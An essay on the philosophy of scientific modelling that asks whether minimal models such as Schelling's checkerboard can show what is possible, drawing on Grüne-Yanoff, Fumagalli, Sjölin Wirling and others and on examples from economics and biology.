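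The last defence is that minimal models have heuristic value, since even a model with no bearing on the evidence may give scientists an idea that they go on to test. Fumagalli can answer that this is not learning by Grüne-Yanoff's own definition. It would count as learning by the looser standard of Claveau and Vergara Fernández, but LMM would then be a much less interesting claim.

However, the line between having an idea and having evidence is not quite so sharp. A detective who suspects the gardener of a theft should become less confident when she remembers that there was also a lodger, even if she has no new evidence against anyone. The official who learned that mild preferences might segregate a city is in a similar position.

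Fumagalli's point applies here again, since the detective takes the lodger seriously only because the detective knows that the lodger lives in the house. The idea of a burglar who can walk through walls would be just as new, but it would make no difference.

### How much depends on the word "minimal"?

Much of the disagreement comes from the strict definition of a minimal model. If no part of a model may resemble anything real, people have almost no basis for judging whether its assumptions could hold, so Fumagalli is right, except perhaps in cases like Tobin's, where a coherent counterexample is enough. If parts of the model may resemble real things, people can have good reasons to think the whole is possible, even when the whole resembles nothing real. Grüne-Yanoff's examples are mostly of this second type, so Fumagalli's objection does little to discredit them, but they also provide little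 support for LMM.

Another problem with the strict definition is that it may fit no model at all. In that case, as *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models* notes, LMM would mean only that we could learn from minimal models if there were any. But Fumagalli's own conclusion, that we cannot learn from minimal models, would then be empty too.

Fumagalli still keeps to the strict definition because he thinks the question would become trivial if "minimal" also covered models whose likeness to a target nobody has established. This is presumably because some of those models do resemble their targets, and no one denies that we can learn from a model that does.

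This is too quick, because an undiscovered likeness does not obviously justify a change of confidence. On the representational view, engineers are not justified in drawing conclusions about a plane from a copy whose likeness to it nobody has checked. It is a real question whether people can be justified in drawing such conclusions before anyone has established the likeness, and Grüne-Yanoff's 2013 paper argues that they can for beliefs about what is possible.

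Grüne-Yanoff had already moved away from the strict definition in that paper, and Fumagalli has since moved in the same direction. In *Minimal Models, Minimal Results*, a later conference abstract, Fumagalli recommends giving up the most stringent definitions of "minimal". He also accepts that people may gain valuable knowledge about what is possible from highly idealised models, including models that leave out known causes or distort the target to make the mathematics manageable.

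Grüne-Yanoff and Fumagalli still disagree about substance. Fumagalli continues to deny that strictly minimal models can, by themselves, justify claims about what is objectively possible for real targets, and he rejects a more recent attempt to dissolve the dispute by distinguishing kinds of possibility. The underlying question is what justifies *S*. Grüne-Yanoff thinks that people can reasonably judge a scenario possible without first tying it to something actual. If Fumagalli is right, every such judgement that deserves our confidence depends on information about real people, animals or markets, and that information limits a model's value.

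## Must the model show what is possible, or only what we cannot rule out?

To refute the belief that something cannot happen, a model has to describe something that really could happen, not just something we cannot rule out. In 2013, Grüne-Yanoff seemed to think that not being able to rule it out was enough. He has since argued, with the philosopher Ylwa Sjölin Wirling, that refuting a necessity hypothesis requires a real possibility, and that this distinction dissolves the dispute with Fumagalli. The distinction clarifies the dispute but leaves Fumagalli's main question open, because we still need a reason to think the model's assumptions describe a real possibility.

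### Two meanings of "possible"

Something is *epistemically* possible for a person or community if nothing they know rules it out. It is *objectively* possible if the world could be that way, whatever anyone knows. Sjölin Wirling and Grüne-Yanoff draw this distinction in *Epistemic and Objective Possibility in Science* (2021), with examples including Norway's vote on EU membership and Goldbach's conjecture.

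Norwegians rejected EU membership in 1994 by about 52 per cent to 48. Anyone who knows this can rule out that they voted to join, so a vote to join is not epistemically possible for that person. But it is objectively possible, because a few per cent of voters could have chosen differently.

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Someone who knows of neither a proof nor a counterexample cannot rule out either that it is true or that it is false. But mathematical truths could not have been otherwise, so one of the two is impossible, even though this person cannot rule it out.

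Showing that something is possible also takes different support from showing that we cannot rule it out. A traveller who has lost her timetable can truthfully say that, for all she knows, a train leaves at midnight. Her ignorance of the schedule is enough to make this true. To show that the railway *could* run a train at midnight, she would need facts about its track, trains and staff.

Ignorance therefore supports claims about epistemic possibility but not about objective possibility. For this reason, the philosopher John Norton would keep epistemic possibilities out of science. He complains that they "allow the assertion of possibilities where prudence would dictate silence" (quoted by Knuuttila, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues in their introduction to the essay collection *Modeling the Possible*, 2025).

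### What follows if nothing rules the scenario out?

Akerlof proved that if his assumptions hold, a market shuts down even though its traders could still gain from trade. If nothing we know rules out these assumptions, then nothing we know rules out such a shutdown either. But the belief that such a shutdown is impossible could still be true, just as a mathematical conjecture can be false even though nobody can rule it out.

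It does follow that we don't *know* the belief to be true. If we did, we could combine it with Akerlof's proof and rule out his assumptions. So an epistemic possibility can refute someone's claim to know that a thing is impossible, but not the claim that it is impossible.

Someone who firmly believes that markets cannot shut down in this way can resist even this conclusion. In his 2013 paper, Grüne-Yanoff describes epistemic possibilities as those "not ruled out by what the agent knows or believes". This person's belief rules out Akerlof's assumptions, though they may not notice the conflict until they see the proof. The model therefore does not describe an epistemic possibility for them.

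To make progress, people judging the model have to set the disputed belief aside and ask whether anything else they believe rules out the model's assumptions. If nothing does, they learn that the disputed belief does not follow from their other beliefs. This matters to someone who thought it did, but much less to someone who held the belief because traders had found some way to do business in every market they had studied.

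The effect on confidence may also be tiny. If a person knows only that nothing rules the assumptions out, their confidence that the assumptions describe an objective possibility could reasonably be 0.5 or 0.001. Their confidence in the disputed belief could then be at most 0.5 or 0.999, respectively.

### What epistemic possibilities are good for

Epistemic possibilities are more useful when the question is what actually happened. Suppose a doctor diagnoses measles from a rash because she can think of no other cause. A second disease that she cannot rule out weakens the diagnosis, even if the patient could not really have caught it.

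Two of the examples in the 2013 paper work in this way. People's moderate impulsiveness is not a safe reason to deny that they discount the future hyperbolically if, for all anyone knows, they restrain themselves in the way Ainslie proposed. Biologists in 1971 could treat Trivers's account of the cleaner fish as a candidate explanation before they knew whether its conditions held. The checkerboard model and Güth's model of preferences are different because they contradict beliefs about what *can* cause segregation and what natural selection *can* favour.

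Some climate scientists also use models to describe possibilities, treating each model in a large collection as showing one possible future without assigning it a probability. Knuuttila and colleagues report that, according to the philosopher Joe Roussos, these scientists seem to mean epistemic possibilities, while some philosophers who defend the practice appear to rely on objective ones. For practical purposes, the epistemic kind may be enough. A town deciding how high to build its sea wall can reasonably prepare for a rise that nobody can rule out, even if scientists later discover that the sea could never have risen so far.

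But if the notion requires no positive support, it counts too many scenarios as possible. The doctor can't strictly rule out a disease that nobody has ever seen, yet this should hardly affect her diagnosis. Philippe Verreault-Julien suggests in the same volume that a stricter notion may be available. On such accounts, a scenario is epistemically possible only if what we know gives it some support. This answers Norton's complaint about ignorance, but it would help Grüne-Yanoff less than the looser notion, since that knowledge would presumably have to include something about people, animals or markets.

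### How Grüne-Yanoff's position changed

*Is credibility a guide to possibility?* counts the 2009 paper among works that take simple models to support claims about objective possibility. In 2013, Grüne-Yanoff wrote that the most relevant possibilities for his examples are epistemic. This reading fitted his view that people learn from a model only in combination with their background beliefs. It also made a model's assumptions seem easy to support, because gaps in our knowledge would be enough.

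However, the 2013 paper also says that the claims it discusses are "about what is possible in this world", which sounds like objective possibility. When the paper turns to self-control, it moves from what we cannot rule out towards what is objectively possible. It starts from the point that our background beliefs do not rule out self-prediction, and concludes that hyperbolic discounting "is indeed possible". This follows if "possible" still means that we cannot rule it out, but not if it means that people could really discount in this way and still restrain themselves.

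In later work, Grüne-Yanoff and Sjölin Wirling separate the two senses of possibility. They argue that we need this distinction to tell which models can refute necessity claims, and that the possibility has to be objective. This corrects the 2013 paper on the point that matters most for the checkerboard model.

It also leaves a choice among several kinds of objective possibility. A spaceship that travels faster than light is logically possible, because it involves no contradiction, but physically impossible. Knuuttila and colleagues also mention biological and economic possibility, and note that it is often unclear how best to understand them. They cite a 2021 paper in which Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien explain a long controversy about theoretical economics in these terms. Economists agree that a model's result follows from its assumptions, but disagree about whether this shows an economic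 possibility or only a mathematical one.

Biologists' language can be ambiguous in the same way. Maynard Smith and Price wrote that they used their model of animal fights mainly to test whether individual selection could account for restraint "even in theory". That might mean that such an explanation is mathematically possible, or that real animals could have evolved restraint through individual selection. Only the second would refute the belief that restraint in real animals requires selection for the good of the group.

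In *Modeling the Possible*, Paul Teller proposes a still narrower notion, on which the possibilities that matter to scientists are those that the actual course of events up to a certain time has not ruled out. Norway could still have voted to join the EU on the morning of the 1994 referendum, but not by the next day. Collin Rice argues against such restrictions because he thinks that learning what would happen in *any* possible system deepens our understanding of real phenomena. Even if Rice is right about understanding, refuting a belief requires a possibility of the kind that the belief denies. An official who thinks that a city cannot become segregated in the next ten years will not change her mind on learning that it could under different physics.

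### Cooperation without neighbourhoods

Sjölin Wirling and Grüne-Yanoff's main case is a computer simulation from 2002. In *Beyond Geography*, Axelrod, Riolo and Cohen asked whether self-interested individuals can keep cooperating when their partners are scattered. In a small town, people who deal with each other tend to have other contacts in common. Earlier research had found that such local interaction promotes cooperation because cooperators form clusters where they meet fewer exploiters. Electronic communication might break up these clusters, and nobody knew whether cooperation would survive without them.

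The simulation has 256 agents, each with four neighbours. Neighbours play the prisoner's dilemma in games of four moves. On each move, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent's strategy consists of the probabilities that it cooperates on the first move, after its partner has cooperated, and after its partner has defected. An agent with probabilities 1, 1 and 0 plays "tit for tat", which means it cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move.

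After each period of games, each agent compares its score with that of its most successful neighbour and adopts the neighbour's strategy if the neighbour scored higher. Agents make mistakes in this comparison 10 per cent of the time. Each of the three probabilities also has a 10 per cent chance of changing at random, which brings new strategies into the population.

Axelrod and colleagues compared three networks. In the first, agents sit on a 16-by-16 grid and play their neighbours. In the second, each agent gets four random partners and keeps them for the whole run. In the third, the program draws new random partners before every period. On the grid, an agent has 12 others exactly three steps away. In a very large random network it would have 36, because an agent's neighbours rarely have other neighbours in common.

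Each run lasted 2,500 periods, and there were 30 runs for each network. The average score per move can range from 1, if everyone always defects, to 3, if everyone always cooperates. Axelrod and colleagues counted a population as successful if its average score reached 2.3, slightly more than the 2.25 that random strategies earn at the start.

| Network | Average score in the last 1,000 periods | Successful runs | Average periods to reach 2.3 | Share of later periods above 2.3 |
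|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 2.56 | 30 of 30 | 24 | 99.7% |
| Random, partners kept | 2.58 | 30 of 30 | 26 | 99.5% |
| Random, partners redrawn | 1.10 | 1 of 30 | 1,923 | 0% |

Cooperation was as strong among scattered partners as on the grid, provided that the partners stayed the same.

Keeping the same partners helps cooperation spread. Suppose two linked agents play tit for tat and everyone else always defects. Over four moves, each of the two earns 12 points from their game together and 3 from each of its three games with defectors, a total of 21. A defector linked to one of them earns 8 from that game and 4 from each of its other three, a total of 20. Because its best-scoring neighbour did better, the defector switches to tit for tat, and cooperation starts to spread. If the program redraws the partners, the two tit-for-tat players will probably no longer be linked. A tit-for-tat player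 whose partners all defect earns only 12 and soon switches to defecting.

This contradicts the necessity claim that cooperation among self-interested individuals requires clustered neighbourhoods. The epistemic reading would make the simulation almost pointless, because Axelrod and colleagues say that nobody knew whether networks without dense clusters could foster cooperation, so it was already epistemically possible that they could. The simulation adds something only if it gives us reason to think that cooperation without clusters really is possible, so Sjölin Wirling and Grüne-Yanoff are right about this case.

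Whether it gives such a reason depends on what the necessity claim is about. If the claim covers every population of agents that adapt to one another, the simulation refutes it directly, because these programs kept cooperating without clusters. If the claim is about human beings, someone has to argue that people could be connected and change their behaviour as the model assumes.

Axelrod and colleagues partly connect their simulation to real networks. They compare the random network to a large company that relies on electronic communication, and write of dispersed networks "now arising all around us". They build in mistakes to make the learning rule realistic. They also conclude only that trust and reciprocity can flourish online to the extent that long-distance contacts last. So the simulation is not strictly minimal, and much of the case that its result is possible for people comes from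 what they say about real networks.

The result also depends on how many moves each game lasts. If games lasted three moves instead of four, each of the two tit-for-tat players in the calculation would earn 15 and a defector beside them 16. The defectors would not switch, so a single pair could not spread cooperation, though a larger group still might. Anyone who uses the simulation to argue about people therefore has to assume that distant partners could stay in contact and deal with one another often enough.

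### Do the two sides talk past each other?

Sjölin Wirling and Grüne-Yanoff hold that the disagreement about minimal models "rests on a misconception of the relevant possibilities" (quoted in Fumagalli). On this view, people who deny that we can learn from such models are either mistaken or talking about something else.

Two people could argue about the checkerboard model only because they use "could" in different senses. One says that, for all we know, mild preferences could divide a city. The other replies that the model does not show that they really could. Both can be correct, and they would have nothing left to argue about once they noticed the difference.

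But this doesn't describe the actual dispute well. Fumagalli's earlier critique mainly targeted the 2009 paper, which Sjölin Wirling herself reads as being about objective possibility. The 2013 paper is easier to misunderstand in this way, but if refuting a necessity claim requires an objective possibility, its defenders can no longer rely on the epistemic sense. They have to show that a minimal model can justify belief in an objective possibility.

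By their own standard, that requires evidence about how the world could be, and the example of Norway suggests where such evidence comes from. We are confident that Norwegians could have voted to join because we know that the result was close and that voters were free to choose either side. This is information about Norway, and a model of an imaginary country with an evenly divided electorate would add nothing to it. Nor could we learn anything about Norway from the model alone. Fumagalli's demand for information about the target therefore seems to apply here too.

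The distinction does help the defenders. Sjölin Wirling and Grüne-Yanoff argue that unrealistic assumptions may do less damage when a model concerns what could be the case than when it concerns what is. No real society gives everyone exactly four contacts, but that is no objection to a model of what is possible if a society could be organised that way. So the defenders may need information about what people are able to do, but they need not show that any existing group is like the model. Fumagalli can still call this information about the target.

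They also accept that their distinction does not explain where the justification comes from. In their chapter of Knuuttila and colleagues' edited volume, they ask under what conditions a model can justify a conclusion about possibility, and why those conditions make it a good guide. They say that philosophers of science have so far given fragmented answers. Their question is close to Fumagalli's question of which properties of a minimal model enable people to learn from it.

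One answer is that a model can show what is possible by being similar to something real. If we have seen a vase break, we know that a similar, undamaged one could break too. Sjölin Wirling's *Extending Similarity-Based Epistemology of Modality with Models* extends this reasoning to science. Scientists build a model that is relevantly similar to a real target, find out what is actually true of the model, and conclude that the same is possible for the target. This is a reasonable account of the way many models support claims about possibility, but it relies on a link to the world that minimal models are supposed to lack.

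### Fumagalli's answer

Fumagalli replied in *Minimal Models, Minimal Results*. The *Program* of Necessity and Possibility in Science lists it as a talk on 8 May 2025 at a workshop in Louvain-la-Neuve, Belgium. An extended abstract is available, but no full paper seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

Fumagalli accepts the distinction between the two kinds of possibility but denies that it settles the matter. He uses the label MEMM ("modal epistemology meets minimal models") for the claim that considering minimal models can enable people to justify claims of objective possibility about real-world targets. (Modal epistemology is the study of how we know what is possible or necessary.) He argues that minimal models cannot do this by themselves. Because he states this thesis in terms of objective possibility, the charge that he is talking about something else no longer applies.

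The abstract names six objections that he means to answer. It does not spell them out, so the explanations here are reconstructions:

- **Imaginary worlds:** we can learn what is possible by exploring a world that someone has made up, as readers do with a realistic novel.
- **Inferential accounts of representation:** on some theories, a model represents a target if people can use it to draw inferences about the target, even if the two are not alike.
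- **Logical possibility:** a coherent model shows at least that its scenario involves no contradiction, and logical possibility is one kind of objective possibility.
- **Hypothetical targets:** scientists also model things that do not exist but might, such as cells with a different genetic system.
- **Fictional targets:** a model may be about something that exists only in a story.
- **Nomologically impossible targets:** scientists can learn from models of things that the laws of nature forbid, such as a perpetual motion machine.

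The last three are the easiest to answer, because Fumagalli's thesis concerns real-world targets. A model of an imaginary cell may teach us a good deal about imaginary cells without showing that a real cell could be like that. To find out, biologists can try to build one. *Modeling the Possible* mentions recent work on genetic systems with six or eight letters instead of the usual four. A working example of this kind shows that such a system is possible, which a coherent description alone could not do.

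The objection from logical possibility is stronger because it is partly right. A consistent model does justify a claim of objective possibility, namely that something is logically possible. This is enough to refute someone who thinks the opposite is true by logic alone, as in Tobin's example. But few people think that racism is *logically* necessary for segregation, and logical possibility is too weak to refute most of the beliefs that Grüne-Yanoff discusses.

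The inferential accounts may cause Fumagalli more trouble. The 2009 definition does not mention inferential use, so a minimal model could still represent a target on such an account. Fumagalli can reply that people can draw an inference without being justified in drawing it, as when horoscope readers draw conclusions about next week. Defenders of these accounts will say that good scientific practice separates justified inferences from unjustified ones. That response seems to merit a full answer, but the abstract does not include one.

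### A pragmatist alternative

*Positive Possibility and Representation in Modeling*, by H.K. Andersen, forthcoming in *Res Philosophica*, suggests that a pragmatist may want to avoid a sharp line between epistemic and objective possibility. Andersen prefers the pragmatist Charles Peirce's distinction between what is genuinely possible and what is possible only in principle.

Doubt helps to tell them apart. For Peirce, people who really doubt a belief stop acting on it and start to investigate. By this standard, a planner who says that segregation without racism is possible, but still treats every segregated city as proof of racism, does not doubt that racism is necessary for segregation.

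Andersen also holds that it is the job of the sciences to determine what is genuinely possible. On this view, if a reasonably well-confirmed model leaves out an outcome, insisting that the outcome is "really" possible makes no difference to experience. By this standard, a minimal model has little authority when it conflicts with a well-confirmed one, but more when it contradicts a belief with hardly any support, since people may then have good reason to stop relying on the belief and look for evidence. The simulation of scattered partners could have this effect by prompting researchers to find out whether online contacts last.

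## What makes a credible model evidence of a real possibility?

A model's credibility is evidence of a real possibility only if the people who find it credible can tell possible scenarios from impossible ones. Grüne-Yanoff has not explained how they do this for minimal models. Other philosophers have suggested ways very simple models can teach us about the world. Most of these proposals reintroduce some likeness between the model and the world, and the rest leave it unclear why we should think the model's scenario is possible.

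### Credible stories about impossible worlds

*Is credibility a guide to possibility?* examines the thesis that the credibility of a toy model (a very simple, highly idealised model such as the checkerboard) is evidence that the model's result is possible. Grüne-Yanoff develops Sugden's comparison of models to realistic novels. Readers of a novel imagine a world that goes beyond the text, filling gaps and drawing out implications. They find that world credible if it is detailed enough, contains no contradiction, and develops plausibly given what the characters want and where they live. He thinks modellers judge the world of a model in the same way.

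Some philosophers similarly argue that imagining a scenario gives us reason to believe it is possible. But people can also imagine impossible things. For example, they can seem to imagine silver with an atomic number other than 47, although nothing with a different atomic number could be silver. Defenders of this view therefore have to explain what constrains imagination to what is possible. Vaidya and Wallner call this the problem of modal epistemic friction.

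The credibility thesis has the same problem, because a story can be coherent and still describe something impossible. In Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report*, police use people who can foresee the future to arrest others before they commit crimes. This requires effects that come before their causes, which may well be impossible, but nothing in the story implies that they are. In an early twentieth-century story, a massive generator disturbs the ether, a substance physicists once believed filled all of space. Readers who did not know that physicists had given up the ether had no reason to find this incredible. If models are credible in the same sense as stories, some credible models may also describe impossible systems.

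Tan (2022), in *Two epistemological challenges regarding hypothetical modeling*, raises a related difficulty about models of things that do not exist but might. Such models can be wrong about what is objectively possible, so we need a way to tell which ones are accurate.

### Can background knowledge make credibility reliable?

Defenders of the thesis could say that models are credible in a different sense from stories, and that no model credible in this sense describes anything impossible. But they would then need a new account of what credibility is and why we are good at recognising it, because the comparison with novels was supposed to explain both.

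A better defence is that credibility is evidence of possibility when people judge it using the right background knowledge. This deals with the ether story, since anyone who knows modern physics will find it incredible. But it is difficult to say which knowledge is right. It can't be everything we know about the actual world, because that would rule out every scenario that isn't actual. It can't be a well-confirmed theory of segregation either, because people use the checkerboard model where they have no such theory.

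Knowledge of natural laws is not enough to judge credibility in most of the standard examples. Schelling challenged a belief about how people behave; it was already clear that the laws of physics allow mild preferences to divide a city. The social sciences have few laws that could take the place of physical ones. *Is credibility a guide to possibility?* therefore argues that defenders should explain which sense of "possible" matters in fields such as economics and biology, which knowledge should inform judgements of credibility, and how people acquire that knowledge.

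These are reasonable demands, but such judgements may still have value if they fail to meet them. A landlord may know that tenants could leave if the rent doubled, without being able to state a theory of tenants or a definition of economic possibility. But the landlord knows this from experience of real tenants. If credibility depends on this kind of experience, people who rely on credibility are using information about the world, as Fumagalli says they must.

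### Whose judgement counts?

Grüne-Yanoff describes judgements of credibility as "driven by empathy, understanding, and intuition", but does not say whose. The ether story shows that readers may disagree about what is credible. They may also be judging different kinds of credibility. Writers of hard science fiction aim to be scientifically credible, while a fantasy novel may be credible only in its psychology. Someone might find Akerlof's traders psychologically credible but doubt that a market without warranties or reputations could exist for long.

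Disagreement does not by itself make such judgements useless. Doctors sometimes disagree about an X-ray, but a good radiologist's opinion is still evidence. The important question is how much more often a judge finds possible scenarios credible than impossible ones. Write *S*, as before, for the claim that the model's assumptions describe a real possibility, and *J* for the fact that a particular judge finds them credible. Bayes' theorem then gives:

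P(*S* | *J*) / P(not-*S* | *J*) = [P(*S*) / P(not-*S*)] × [P(*J* | *S*) / P(*J* | not-*S*)]

Suppose we are 0.5 confident in *S* before hearing the judge's opinion, and the judge finds 90 per cent of possible scenarios credible. (All these numbers are invented.)

- If the judge also finds 30 per cent of impossible scenarios credible, our confidence in *S* should rise to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75.
- If the judge finds 80 per cent of impossible scenarios credible, it should rise only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 0.53.

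Someone who checks only whether a model's assumptions fit together is probably more like the second judge, because the parts of an impossible story can fit together just as well as those of a possible one.

It is also hard to tell how good a judge is. Radiologists learn from later tests which shadows were tumours, but no test shows which markets could have existed but never did. If something a judge finds credible later happens, the judge was right, but if it never happens, it may still have been possible. Training may make some people worse judges. Economists who have worked for years with models of two types of perfectly rational trader may find such traders credible simply because they are used to them.

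### Learning what is possible from similar things

Sjölin Wirling, who raised the challenge to credibility, also offers a similarity-based account, which extends the philosopher Sònia Roca-Royes's explanation of how we know about everyday possibilities. Suppose a prospective buyer wants to know whether Joey, a young horse, could jump a 1.3-metre fence. Milton and Clover, two horses of the same breed and size, have done so, and this justifies the buyer in thinking that Joey could too. Roca-Royes calls Milton and Clover Joey's epistemic counterparts, meaning they are similar to him in the respects that matter for the question.

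Which respects matter depends on what we want to know. If Clover has had a foal, this doesn't show that Joey, a stallion, could have one. And if the buyer knows of no similar horse that has jumped 2.55 metres, the buyer should remain undecided about whether Joey could. (The world record holder cleared 2.47.)

Sjölin Wirling suggests that when scientists have no suitable counterpart, they can build one. For example, to learn whether a plan to secure more fresh water could disturb the ecosystem of San Francisco Bay, they can build a hydraulic scale model of the bay. They match the initial salt levels and the flow of tides and rivers, but can ignore surface tension. Anyone can then observe what actually happens in the model. If the model is similar enough to the bay in the relevant respects, the same thing could happen in the bay.

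One advantage of models over imagination is that they have to be specific. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen complained that a person can imagine a naturally purple cow without knowing any genetics, so imagining one hardly shows there could be one. Modellers cannot be so vague, because a program will not run and an equation will not yield a result if they leave out the details. Other people can also inspect the same model, which makes disagreements easier to resolve. But an explicit assumption may still be impossible, since a program can run even if it assumes that water flows uphill.

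For this reason, Sjölin Wirling's account depends mainly on similarity. This is awkward because, as she notes, philosophers often say that we can learn about possibilities from toy models precisely because the models are too unlike their targets to show what is actually the case. She replies that something must separate good models of possibilities from bad ones, and that similarity is one answer among several. She also points out that accounts meant to do without similarity may still rely on it. In Rice's work on fluids, for instance, model and fluid must behave alike on a large scale.

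On this account, a planner could still learn from the checkerboard model what is possible in Chicago, but only after establishing that people there resemble the tokens in the relevant ways. The checkerboard would then no longer be a minimal model in any of the three senses.

The similarity may not have to be very close, however. *Learning from Non-Causal Models* (Nappo 2020) argues that we can learn about a target from a model without knowing or predicting any similarity between their *causal* features. A pendulum and an electric circuit illustrate the idea, though the example is not Nappo's. Gravity pulls the pendulum back, while electrical forces drive the current, so the causes are quite different. But an engineer who knows that the same equation describes both can learn from the pendulum that small, well-timed pushes add up to a large swing. The engineer can then expect something similar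 in the circuit.

Nappo presents this view as a "cautious middle ground" between two others. Nancy Cartwright and Mary Hesse think we can learn from a model only if it identifies causal factors present in the target, while Grüne-Yanoff requires no similarity at all. Nappo's thesis doesn't strictly contradict Grüne-Yanoff's, since we might be able to learn both from models with non-causal similarities and from models with none. But it weakens Grüne-Yanoff's case, because his examples may work only because of some non-causal similarity that he has overlooked.

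### Two simulated stock markets

Casini goes further than Grüne-Yanoff and claims that some minimal models can explain what actually happens. His examples are two simulations of how traders set the price of an asset, such as a share. According to the efficient market hypothesis, the price always reflects all available information, so it changes only when there is news. But in real markets, very large price changes are far more common than a bell curve would predict. Changes also tend to be followed by changes of similar size, though it is hard to predict whether the price will go up or down.

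An invented example shows how these two patterns can go together. Suppose that one day in ten is turbulent. The standard deviation of daily price changes, which is roughly their typical distance from the average, is 3 per cent on turbulent days and 0.5 per cent on calm ones. Over all days, it is about 1.06 per cent. If the changes followed a single bell curve with this spread, the price would move by more than 4 per cent on about one day in 6,000. With the mix of calm and turbulent days, it moves that much on about one day in 55. If turbulent days also come in runs, a large change today makes a large change tomorrow more likely.

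In 1999 Thomas Lux and Michele Marchesi simulated a market in which traders create such turbulence themselves. Fundamentalists buy when the price is below the asset's fundamental value, roughly what its future income is worth today, and sell when it is above. Chartists buy when they are optimistic and sell when they are pessimistic, and their mood depends on the price trend and the opinions of other chartists. Traders switch between the two strategies by comparing profits. When the share of chartists exceeds a critical level, the market suddenly becomes turbulent. Price changes cluster and include many extreme ones, even though changes in the fundamental value follow a bell curve and do not cluster.

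In another simulation, which Brian Arthur and colleagues published in 1997, each trader has 100 rules for forecasting the price. Traders use whichever rule has been most accurate in similar conditions, and they periodically replace their worst rules with new combinations of the others. If they replace rules slowly, they gradually stop using those based on price trends, and the market behaves as the efficient market hypothesis predicts. If they do it quickly, they keep using trend-based rules and the realistic patterns appear.

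Both simulations refute the belief that large price changes require outside shocks, provided that they describe real possibilities. Casini thinks they also show that real price patterns depend on differences between traders. He offers several reasons for taking the results to hold outside the models:

- The assumptions about traders are more plausible than the standard assumption that everyone is alike and perfectly rational, and similar patterns arise from differences between particles in physics and between organisms in biology.
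- The results survive changes in the starting conditions and the numerical settings.
- Two quite different mechanisms produce the same patterns.

Not all of this is convincing. The result of Arthur's simulation depends on how fast traders learn, and Casini admits that this setting has no clear meaning in a real market. Both simulations also contain traders who differ from one another, so they show at most that such differences can produce the patterns, not that the patterns depend on them. For that, Casini would need evidence that nothing else produces the patterns, and the failure of one standard theory is weak evidence of that.

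Casini also says that the checkerboard supports only negative conclusions because its result is less robust. But Muldoon and colleagues call that result "extremely robust". They report that researchers had tried a wide range of preferences and definitions of a neighbourhood, and that segregation appeared in every case Muldoon and colleagues knew of. Pancs and Vriend's agents who disliked being in the majority as much as being in the minority are an exception. If robustness were enough, the checkerboard would explain segregation in real cities, but the evidence does not show that it does. Casini's better argument is that different causes may produce similar segregation in different cities, so we can't assume that one of them is at work everywhere. But this could be equally true of markets.

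Casini's criteria are more useful for claims about what is possible. If many different assumptions lead to the same result, people need to believe only that one set of them could hold. They still need a reason to believe this, which in Casini's account comes from what we know about real traders and from analogies with other systems. Casini accepts that both simulations have some similarity to real markets and argues that we could learn nothing from a model with none. He therefore proposes to delete "similarity" from the definition of a minimal model, though his revised version keeps "resemblance", which is hard to distinguish from it. The deletion preserves the claim that we can learn from minimal models, but only by allowing them to resemble the world.

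### Can a toy model describe a real tendency?

Another response is to claim less for the model. Perhaps the checkerboard describes a tendency that Chicago has, or a way it might have become segregated, without predicting or explaining what happens there.

Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, start from a model of the solar system that contains only the Sun and one planet. It leaves out many things that affect the planet's orbit, but this does little harm because physicists can use Newton's mechanics to add them. The checkerboard has no such theory behind it, and neither does a model of incomes that Adrian Drăgulescu and Victor Yakovenko published in 2000, which treats people like molecules in a gas. Its agents have no preferences or expectations, only money, which they exchange in pairs while the total stays the same.

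This simple model captures important features of the income distribution in many real economies, which is roughly exponential except among the richest. In an exponential distribution, about 37 per cent of people have more than the average and about 5 per cent have more than three times the average. But real people, unlike the model's agents, have preferences and expectations, so it is unclear what we can learn from the match about how their incomes arise.

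Reutlinger and colleagues argue that we can't simply assume such models are accurate about the factors that matter and wrong only about those that don't. Income and education may well affect segregation, for example, and whether agents exchange all of their money or only some of it seems to matter in the income model.

Alternatively, a model might describe what a system is disposed to do when nothing interferes. *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain* (Verreault-Julien, 2023) illustrates this with falling objects. Without air resistance, gravity would make a leaf accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared. Air resistance slows real leaves, but physicists know how it combines with gravity. Nobody has a comparable law for how mild preferences combine with discrimination and differences in income.

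Reutlinger and colleagues conclude that some toy models provide only how-possibly understanding, which in their view means that a person grasps a how-possibly explanation of the phenomenon. Simplicity makes a model easier to grasp. Peter Hedström's more realistic simulation of youth unemployment in Stockholm has 87,924 agents based on demographic data, so it is unlikely that anyone could grasp it as a whole.

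This comes close to Grüne-Yanoff's original view, because the model need not represent the actual causes accurately. But the claim that an explanation is possible still needs support, since someone who doubts that people could behave like Schelling's tokens will also doubt that the model gives a possible explanation of segregation.

Nguyen (2019), in *It's Not a Game*, thinks toy models can represent the world accurately if people interpret them properly, even if the models are not appropriately similar to the world. A road map that shows a motorway in blue is still accurate, because competent readers don't conclude that the motorway itself is blue. Similarly, people who see the checkerboard become segregated should not conclude that every city whose residents have weak preferences about their neighbours' skin colour will become segregated too. Nguyen translates the result into the weaker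 claim that such a city has a "susceptibility towards global segregation".

A city can have such a susceptibility without becoming segregated, just as a smoker can be susceptible to lung cancer without developing it. The claim is therefore less precise than the model's result but applies to many more cases. Nguyen also thinks it plausible that such toy models can give the actual explanation of what they describe.

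Nguyen's account explains well how a model can be about something it does not resemble. But interpreting a model only gives us a claim about cities, and we still need to find out whether the claim is true. We know that smokers are susceptible to lung cancer because researchers have compared them with people who do not smoke. To know that cities are susceptible to segregation, we would need some evidence about cities, or at least about the people in them. Nguyen's claim is also stronger than the one Grüne-Yanoff needs. It attributes a tendency to segregate to every city whose residents have mild preferences, while Grüne-Yanoff needs only the possibility of segregation in one such city.

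### A real tendency that explains nothing

Verreault-Julien agrees with Nguyen that the checkerboard represents a real disposition, but agrees with Reutlinger and colleagues that it gives only a how-possibly explanation. Something can have a disposition that doesn't explain what happens to it. For example, if someone smashes a fragile mug with enormous force while it is well protected by its packaging, its fragility is not why it breaks.

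An actual explanation has the form "*p* because *q*", where *p* is what we want to explain and *q* is what explains it. A how-possibly explanation has the form "it is possible that *p* because *q*". In the mug's case, *p* and *q* are both true, but *p* is not true because of *q*. Verreault-Julien thinks the same holds for the checkerboard. Many cities are segregated, and mild preferences do tend to cause segregation, but they did not cause it in those cities.

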